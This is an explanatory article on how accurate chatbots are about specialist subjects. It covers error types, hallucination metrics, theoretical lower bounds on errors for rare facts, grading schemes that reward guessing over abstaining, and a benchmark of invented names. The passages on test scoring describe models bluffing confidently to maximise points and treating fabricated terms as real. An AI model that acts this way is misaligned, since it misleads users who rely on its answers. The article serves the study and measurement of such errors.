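# How accurate chatbots are when they describe specialist subjects, and where their errors concentrate

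## What counts as a factual error in a chatbot's description

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe specialist subjects in fluent prose that reads like a textbook, but some of their statements are false. These errors are usually called hallucinations, a term that covers anything a language model presents as fact that is false or has no basis in any source. Published error rates for specialist subjects vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as errors and divide the count by different totals.

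### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the parameters until it predicts the next word well. The chatbot writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) emphasizes that nothing in the training text is labeled true or false. The model is given examples of fluent language and learns to approximate their pattern. A wrong wingspan for a moth can fit that pattern as well as the right one, especially if the moth seldom appears in the training text.

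The model has no stored page on the moth to consult. What it can produce about the animal comes from the same parameters as its grammar. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish models that answer from their parameters alone from models that also use tools such as search engines. Looking up documents before answering is called retrieval, and a test that forbids it is called a closed-book test. On a set of biographies, gpt-5-thinking, a model from August 2025, had an average error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

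A model that can search still relies on the knowledge in its parameters. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for instance to interpret an acronym in the question. A search can also return a page that is wrong, or one about a neighbouring species.

### Kinds of error

*Fabrication* means describing something that doesn't exist as if it were real, such as a judgment, with parties and a date, that no court ever gave. *Substitution* means stating a fact about one thing as if it were about another. Willow tits dig their own nest holes in rotten wood, while marsh tits, which look almost identical, use holes they find. A chatbot that says marsh tits dig their own holes is describing willow tits. *Omission* means leaving out a fact that a competent specialist would have included because the reader needs it, such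 as the risk of birth defects in an account of the acne drug isotretinoin. *False attribution* means citing a real source for something it does not say, as when a chatbot cites Donoghue v Stevenson, the 1932 decision on a manufacturer's duty of care to consumers, for a rule about when a contract is void. An *outdated fact* is one that used to be true, such as the giant panda's official status as Endangered, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature changed to Vulnerable in 2016.

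Published classifications divide these errors differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate contradictions of known facts from fabrications. Their examples, a wrong capital for Saudi Arabia and a woman who travelled to Mars, are errors almost anyone can catch. *HAD* (2025) has a type for invented entities but groups mixed-up individuals with missing key details under "factual inference error", although a checker has to find each in a quite different way. The closest published category to false attribution is "reference error" in *C-FAITH* (2025), in which a reply supports its claim with a quotation, book or website but gets the cited content wrong.

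Researchers also disagree about how broadly to use the word "hallucination." *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the field has too many definitions, and that anyone alleging a hallucination should first specify what counts as true. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for text that departs from the training data or the user's input, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. By that definition, a chatbot that repeats a mistake from its training data has not hallucinated, though the distinction is of little use to someone looking up a dosage.

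Researchers disagree about whether hedging should change how a wrong answer is classified. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error but not a hallucination, and Yona and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. The grading scheme of Jackson and colleagues labels a wrong date "incorrect" even if the reply is tentative, and exempts only replies that give no answer.

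Some errors recur every time a chatbot is asked the same question, while others appear only sometimes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates persistent falsehoods, such as those due to outdated information or to myths in the training text, from random but plausible ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction by rewording the question, which corrects some wrong answers, while others stay wrong in every phrasing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* uses "confabulation" for the random kind, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for the persistent kind. Asking a question several times therefore exposes random errors, but not an error the model repeats every time, such as the claim that the marsh tit digs its own nest.

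### Counting right, wrong and unanswered

The simplest tests use short questions with one right answer. Jackson and colleagues sort the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply of "I don't know" or a refusal to answer counts as not attempted.

*Accuracy* is right answers as a share of all questions, and the *abstention rate* is abstentions as a share of all questions. The *hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right:

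hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The *index* subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The Net Score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, runs from −100 to 100, and the best model scores 67.

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers 680 correctly and guesses wrongly on 70% of the rest. Model B answers 450 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. Neither gives a partly right answer.

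| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 450 |
| Wrong | 224 | 22 |
| Abstained | 96 | 528 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 4% |
| Index | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 5% |

Model A scores slightly higher on the index despite giving ten times as many wrong answers, because each right answer cancels a wrong one. If a wrong answer subtracted 1.14 times what a right one adds, the two models would tie. If it subtracted twice as much, B would lead by 40.6 to 23.2. A is the better choice for a pub quiz, but B looks much better for deciding which mushrooms to eat, and the index alone doesn't show this. A model that declined every question would also score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' 2025 ranking, an oddity they acknowledge.

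The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Model A's rate is 70%, but a quarter of its answers are wrong. The rate can also rise while a model gets better. If Model B correctly answered 500 of the questions it now declines and still made the same 22 mistakes, its rate would rise from 4% to 44%.

Comparing hallucination rates across studies is nearly meaningless without checking how each study defines the rate. OpenAI counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. By OpenAI's definition, their hallucination rates are 75% and 26%. If wrong answers are instead counted as a share of the questions each model failed to get right, the rates are 99% and 33%.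 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses another definition. Its "response-level hallucination rate" is the share of replies containing any error, in conversations where users had already reported an error.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help identify the wrong answers. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

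### Why a description fails more often than a single answer

Answering a question about a bird's clutch size takes one claim, while a description of the bird might contain twenty. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, and an error in one doesn't change the odds of an error in the others, the chance that the description has no errors is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two in three such descriptions would contain at least one mistake, even though the average is one mistake per description.

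OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one major error. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reported that 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong and 22.0% of its replies had at least one major error. The second figure would be the same or higher if it also counted minor errors.

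The claims in a real text aren't independent, but the dependence between them seems weak. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. When they planted a false detail in the opening sentence, accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the next sentence but did not fall overall in the text after the opening. The share of correct claims did fall with length, from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. The researchers attribute this drop to the model using up its more reliable knowledge and moving on to less reliable details.

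Differences between subjects probably distort the calculation more. Suppose half the species in a test are familiar, with each claim 99% likely to be right, and half are obscure, with each claim 91% likely to be right. The average is still 95%, but 82% of the familiar descriptions are free of error, against 15% of the obscure ones, and the overall share is 48% instead of 36%. The average describes neither group, and a reader who tries a chatbot on robins and foxes will greatly overestimate its accuracy on mites.

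### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

To score a description, researchers usually have a language model split it into short claims that each carry one piece of information. "The willow tit, a small bird of damp woodland, digs its own nest hole" becomes three claims, about size, habitat and nesting. The scoring program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. *Precision* is the share of claims that are supported.

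Whether a program counts a claim as an error depends partly on which sources it checks. An early method checked each biography against a single Wikipedia page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it was using only the page for the actor Lanny Flaherty. Zhao and colleagues added a web search for claims that failed the Wikipedia check. Their method agreed with human checkers 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the early one.

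Many scoring programs count a claim as an error if they find no evidence for it, even when nothing contradicts it. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) separates the two cases, labelling claims as supported, contradicted or not supported, and "not supported" was the largest group for every model tested. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that checking the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered measured precision by about twenty points. They also audited 300 claims by hand. Where both human checkers agreed, the automatic scorer was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so many of the supposed errors were not errors. This problem is probably worst for obscure subjects, where the web has the least evidence and the models may also be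 weakest.

An answer can also score 100% on precision while leaving out important facts, as a two-sentence account of isotretinoin would if it didn't mention birth defects. To catch such omissions, a researcher needs a list of facts the answer should contain. *Recall* is the share of those facts that the answer covers. Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically from retrieved documents and weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. This takes little human effort, but it can't detect the omission of a fact that the documents also lack.

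In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) had human annotators verify the lists instead. Their scheme also handles questions that a flat list of required facts doesn't suit. An answer might need to name any two of the many dishes that use an ingredient, or give the steps of a process in the right order. Essential facts carry 60% of the weight. Each check earns 1 point if the answer meets it, half a point if it comes close (the right genus but the wrong species, for instance), nothing if the content is missing, and −2 if the answer contradicts it. A contradicted check also counts twice in the denominator. With ten equally important checks, an answer that meets seven and omits three scores 0.70, while one that meets seven and contradicts three scores 1 ÷ 13, or 0.08. This scheme penalizes wrong statements far more heavily than the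 index does, which seems more appropriate for medicine or law.

### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about rare or invented names, including false premises (untrue assumptions built into a question) | Fabrication; failure to abstain; the effect of rarity | Omission; how often everyday questions go wrong |
| Short-answer question sets across many fields | Wrong answers, abstention and calibration, on one scale for every model | Omission; false attribution; errors that arise only in longer text |
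| Comparison with reference data, meaning expert-made records such as a species database | Substitution; wrong ranges and measurements; outdated facts, if the record is current | Anything the record has no field for |
| Automatic claim-by-claim scoring | Errors throughout a long answer; omissions, given a list of required facts | True claims without online evidence, which it may count as errors |
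| Marking by clinicians | Omission and error, weighed by the danger to a patient | Errors outside the marker's own specialty |
| Marking by lawyers | Fabricated cases; false attribution; superseded law | False attribution, if the marker doesn't open each cited source |
| The same questions for chatbots and experts | Whether chatbots do better or worse than people in the field | Whatever the questions leave out |
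| Studies of readers | Which errors people notice, believe or act on | How often chatbots make them |

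## Why theory predicts more errors on rare facts

Language models seldom misspell words but often get obscure dates wrong. OpenAI explains the difference using photographs of pets. A program can learn to label each photograph "cat" or "dog" because cats and dogs look different, but it can't learn to label each one with the pet's birthday, however many examples it gets, because nothing in the picture depends on that date. Spelling also follows patterns that a model can learn, while most dates don't. Researchers have used this contrast to derive minimum error rates for certain models, which hold even if every sentence in the training text is true.

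### Estimating what the training text leaves out

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones, and their result covers only the arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because anyone who knows the rule can work it out without having seen the two numbers compared. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, and someone who hasn't read it somewhere can only guess.

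Suppose, for example, that a model's training text contains 1,000 records of obscure beetles, each stating that a collector found a certain species at a certain site on a certain day. Some finds appear in several publications, so the 1,000 records describe only 350 different finds.

| Times a find appears | Finds | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 |
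| Total | 350 | 1,000 |

How likely is it that the next record will describe a find the training text doesn't mention? Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one record out at random and look for its find among the other 999. It will be missing if the find appears only once, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 records. The record taken out would therefore have been news 20% of the time, and the next record should be news about 20% of the time as well. In general, the Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of records. (The divisor is the 1,000 records, not the 350 finds.)

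Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. About 20% of real beetle records describe finds missing from the training text, so if a calibrated model writes its own records, roughly 20% or more of them must also be missing from that text. The model has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. With 500 species, 1,000 sites and 10,000 days, there are 5 billion possible records. If collectors have made 4,000 finds in all, fewer than one in a million of the combinations missing from the training text is real, so practically all of that 20% will be false.

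The count of 200 single-mention finds only indicates how much the training text leaves out. The model has seen those finds and might repeat every one correctly, so the argument doesn't imply that it must get them wrong.

### The bound and its assumptions

For the simplest version of their assumptions, Kalai and Vempala proved that

h ≥ m − c − 3r/q − √(6 ln(6/q) ÷ n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

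| Symbol | Meaning | Beetle example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the model's statements that are false | At least 0.4% |
| m | Facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of records | 0.20 |
| c | Miscalibration, from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1 | 0 |
| r | Number of true statements divided by number of plausible false ones | 0.0000008 |
| q | Chance that the bound fails | 0.01 |
| n | Number of records in the training text | 1,000 |

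The guaranteed minimum is tiny here because the last term, which allows for chance in sampling, is 0.196 and offsets nearly all of m. With 100 million records and the same m and r, that term shrinks to 0.0006 and the minimum rises to 19.9%. The theorem therefore gives a useful minimum only for large bodies of text, like those language models train on.

The lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate cannot be raised much above m. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that picks an unseen statement at random with probability m and otherwise repeats one from its training text. This model would be useless as a chatbot, but its error rate never exceeds m.

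Adding more text won't necessarily lower m, the share of items that appear exactly once. In many collections, such as those where a few items are very common and most are rare, this share stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate text before training, so a species account copied onto fifty websites may count as a single mention.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Mistakes in the training text would tend to raise the error rate. The proof also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is the assumption that matters most for specialist subjects. This isn't true of where beetles live. Diving beetles aren't found on dry sand dunes, for example, and a model that has learned some ecology can guess sites better than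 chance. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that facts with a mild pattern may not fit their assumptions. The proof's minimum error rate therefore applies better to collection dates than to habitats.

A model can also avoid errors by giving up calibration. If it only repeats the 350 finds it has seen, it makes no mistakes, its c is about 0.20, and the bound falls to zero. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that poor calibration alone isn't enough to avoid errors. They define "innovation" as the probability that a model produces something outside its training text. They proved that if truths are scarce and unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't remove the problem while the model continues to innovate, so a model can be safe on arbitrary facts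 only if it stops making statements it hasn't seen.

### Recognizing a true statement and producing one

Kalai and Vempala wrote about the subject again in 2025, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in the technical paper that OpenAI summarized. They compared producing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones, which seems easier.

Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let E be the number of plausible falsehoods and V the number of valid statements. Any language model can take this test: accept a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E, and reject it otherwise. The paper proves that

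error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − c

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. As before, c measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that passes the test and the share of real text that passes.

The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter accepts a falsehood, the model produces that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which adds directly to its errors. If the sorter rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still produce as much rejected material as real text contains. But it produces each rejected truth with a probability of at most 1/E, so together these truths make up at most V/E of its output, and falsehoods must make up the rest of the rejected material. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the sorting test.

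If a beetle is known from one specimen, the question of what day of the year it was collected has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each day a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which is a sorting error rate of 50% because true and false answers carry equal weight. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. For spelling, where sorting is nearly perfect, the minimum is close to zero.

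This version of the theory covers questions as well as free writing, and it allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. Its result for arbitrary facts is much the same as the 2023 paper's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Sorting can be hard for reasons other than rarity. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. OpenAI's paper attributes this kind of error to the model, since counting letters follows a clear rule. It also lists two other causes of error, which are mistakes copied from the training text and questions unlike anything in that text. Any of these can make a chatbot wrong about even a famous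 bird.

Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated, because training penalizes the model for giving low probability to what people actually wrote. If the model produced too much or too little of the material that passes the sorting test, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the excess or shortfall. This argument applies to a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Chatbots then go through *post-training*, in which developers adjust them to be helpful and accurate, and this can make them less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before post-training and less so afterward.

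### Why a model might guess instead of abstaining

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the paper reviews, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

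They propose penalizing mistakes and telling the model how. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so guessing pays only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.)

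| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

A model that is 30% sure of a beetle's collection site should guess under ordinary grading and abstain under the new rule. The index described earlier subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5. When t is 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, which seems closer to what someone identifying mushrooms would want.

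Printing the threshold in the question lets one model adjust when it answers and score best under every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often scores better under some penalties and worse under others than a model that answers more often, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty is fair. The researchers also want the rule added to the tests that developers already compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would do little to offset the many that reward guessing.

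The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only how to get the most points on a test. It doesn't prove that chatbots bluff because developers train them to maximise those points, which is a claim about developers' behaviour. That claim is plausible, though developers can clearly resist the incentive, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on many SimpleQA questions.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion than these theorems support. They argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for any language model, however large.

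One of their proofs uses *diagonalization*, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinities are larger than others. If we list every possible model and every possible question, we can define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

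Their third argument is about capacity. At most about 2^c different models can be described in c bits, but the number of possible ways to assign answers to questions grows without limit as the questions get longer. So for most of those assignments, no model of that size answers every question correctly.

The capacity argument is the most relevant to beetles, because looking up a collection date doesn't involve the halting problem, and facts about beetles aren't chosen to contradict a particular model. But under all three arguments, a model fails whenever it doesn't give the right answer, so they show that no model can answer every question correctly. Answering "I don't know" counts as a failure by this standard, even though it isn't a false statement. Mohsin and colleagues note that a model could refuse to answer an undecidable question, and they treat the refusal as a sign of incompleteness.

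OpenAI's paper gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else, never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala likewise warned in 2023 against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to a calibrated model that must produce arbitrary facts from its training alone. It doesn't cover a model that abstains, because abstaining breaks calibration, or one that uses retrieval, because a fact the model can look up is no longer unseen.

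Models can avoid some hallucinations by searching for facts or declining to answer, so calling hallucination inevitable is too strong, but neither method is a complete solution. Search can't find a beetle record that nobody has put online, and when a search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. A model that declines to answer withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones, and how many it withholds depends on how well it can tell them apart.

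### Expressing doubt instead of refusing

Yona and colleagues measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They take one of each at random and check how often the model was more confident in the right one. Random confidence would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The simulated model described earlier, which had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to get its errors down to 5%, scored 0.71. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and it would withhold less than 5% only with a score of 0.95 or higher. The published results include older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may separate right answers from wrong ones better.

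Yona and colleagues therefore propose *faithful uncertainty* as a third option besides answering and refusing. The model gives its best answer in words that match its internal confidence. "I'm sure" should mean that it would give the same answer if asked again, and "I think, but I'm not certain" that it might well give a different one. Suppose a model names a hundred collection sites with 60% confidence in each, and 60 are right. Refusing to answer would withhold the 60 correct sites, while stating all hundred flatly would mislead the reader about the other 40. Hedging gives the reader all hundred as leads to check.

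They argue that this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's wording has to match only its own internal state, not the world. They concede that current models do this badly. It is also hard to teach, because a fixed set of training examples may train a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know, or to sound certain about something it doesn't. A model could also learn to hedge whenever a name looks rare, without drawing on its actual confidence.

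One objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express uncertainty only about a particular date or line of code and state the rest plainly. Another objection is that better methods could extract a usable signal of what is true that models may already contain. Yona and colleagues consider this worth pursuing but doubt that such a signal covers every rare fact.

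Errors that a model makes confidently every time are a harder problem. If it always places a beetle in the wrong valley, faithful uncertainty lets it state that location without a hedge, and Yona and colleagues accept that only more knowledge would fix this. Hedging a mistake is useful but doesn't correct it, and some of the promised reduction in hallucinations comes from their definition, which doesn't count hedged mistakes.

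### What the theory predicts for specialist subjects

The 2023 bound applies separately to each kind of fact, with its own value of m, so two kinds of fact from the same field can have very different minimum error rates. The field itself should matter mainly because it affects which facts people ask about. In zoology, a chatbot should be less likely to err on the robin's usual clutch size than on the day a collector caught a particular weevil. In law, it should be less likely to err on the holding in Donoghue v Stevenson than on a procedural rule of one county's court.

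*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on rarely recorded knowledge. It reports that models do well on common medical conditions and standard bar exam questions, but poorly on rare diseases, local statutes and seldom-cited cases.

Within a single description, errors should also be more common in details that a model can't infer from similar cases. A model can infer much of an obscure beetle's anatomy from related species, so it could describe the wing cases correctly but get the collector's name and the altitude where the beetle was collected wrong.

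However, the theorems cover only facts that the training text never states, not everything people mean by "rare". Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times. Their example is the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in many places, yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many. Badhe and colleagues add that each mention of a fact during training adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and later adjustments for more common material can overwrite what the model learned from a few mentions. Both explanations predict that errors decline gradually as mentions accumulate, which the bound alone does not predict. Experiments that vary how often a fact appears in training can test for this decline.

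## Experiments with rare and invented names

Accuracy declines gradually as subjects get rarer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy kept rising long after the first few mentions, as the explanations based on limited capacity and overwriting predict. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

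People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about rare subjects are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the number of documents probably caused the difference in accuracy between common and rare subjects.

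Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci-003) was right 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a much smaller model. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Questions about countries were an exception, because models often got them right even for obscure subjects, apparently by guessing from the subject's name.

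A more recent experiment changed only the name and kept the fact the same. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, about 500 things that each have a common name and a rare one. For example, one question asked for the genre of the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", and another asked for the genre of "BFP4F", the same game. Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common name. If this holds for species, a chatbot may give a beetle's habitat correctly when asked about its current Latin name but get it wrong when asked about an older synonym.

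Models differ in whether they guess or abstain on rare subjects. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B both got fewer questions right as subjects became rarer, but GPT-4's hallucination rate fell while Llama 2-70B's rose. Invented names are a good way to study this difference because a model can't know anything about them, so abstaining is the only right response.

### Building names for things that don't exist

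Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 names for *PHANTOMBENCH*. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works. To make a term, they replaced half the words in a real one with words from other terms or with blended words. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make an event name, they attached a phrase from one real name to a common pattern from others, as in "Battle for Wagner".

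Jung and Gonen then searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four patterns of capital letters, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They thinned out the rest so that no pattern was too common. A name missing from Dolma could still be real, especially if someone coined it after 2023, when the collection ends. When they had a model check 2,260 of the names with Google Search, it flagged 4.6% as real, but leaving these out hardly changed the results.

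The four basic kinds of question asked whether the thing exists, what it means, when it arose or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, which could mean denying that the thing exists, admitting ignorance, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else. Jung and Gonen count every other reply as a hallucination and calculate the rate as a share of all replies. For invented names, this equals the hallucination rate defined earlier, because there are no right answers to leave out of the total.

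On a sample of 120 replies, the judge's ratings matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' ratings matched one another. The scoring rule is more questionable. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A chatbot that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has probably said nothing false, yet its reply counts as a hallucination unless it hedges. This probably inflates the figures for questions about meaning more than those for other questions.

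### The effect of a false premise

A question such as "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" falsely assumes that the term exists. The table shows how often six of the models treated invented terms as real, on a subset of 1,060.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
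| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, wrongly accepted about 6% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about 42% when asked what they meant. For invented events, places and works, the figures were 9% and 31%. It did no better on terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a year older, though it was much less likely to supply a date for an invented event. Users who aren't sure of a name can therefore reduce the risk of a false answer by first asking whether it exists.

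The false premise can't be the whole explanation. "When was it first introduced?" and "What does it mean?" both assume that a term exists, yet most of the models were far less likely to give a date than a definition. Llama 3.1 8B was even less likely to date a term than to say that it exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because a date has to be specific, while almost any plausible definition will do. Questions about a term's origin, uses and related concepts also allow many plausible answers, and models did worse on these than on questions about dates and places. The scoring may contribute too, because a reply that treats the term as real but gives no date can count as an abstention.

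Models also hallucinated slightly more often when a name was more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2 between a name's plausibility and the rate at which models described it. Sometimes a model described a real thing with a similar name without mentioning the switch. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", it might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. A reader is unlikely to notice such a substitution. Tests described later added false details to patients' cases and false assumptions to legal queries.

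### Size and specialist training

Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8B model. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers, seemed to improve when it reasoned longer, explaining 41% of terms instead of 55%. But it often hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and for questions about place it finished only a quarter of its replies. The unfinished replies don't count, so the improvement may not be real.

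Jung and Gonen compared three models that had extra medical or legal training with general models from the same families. One would expect the specialized models to recognize invented terms in their own fields.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

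MedGemma hallucinated about half as often as its general counterpart, but BioMistral and SaulLM did worse than theirs. A model trained on specialist text may learn to write more fluently about a field without learning which terms belong to it, but three small models are too few to show that this happened.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines too many questions. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B did best on invented names, but they also tended to decline more often when asked about common names of real things.

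### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

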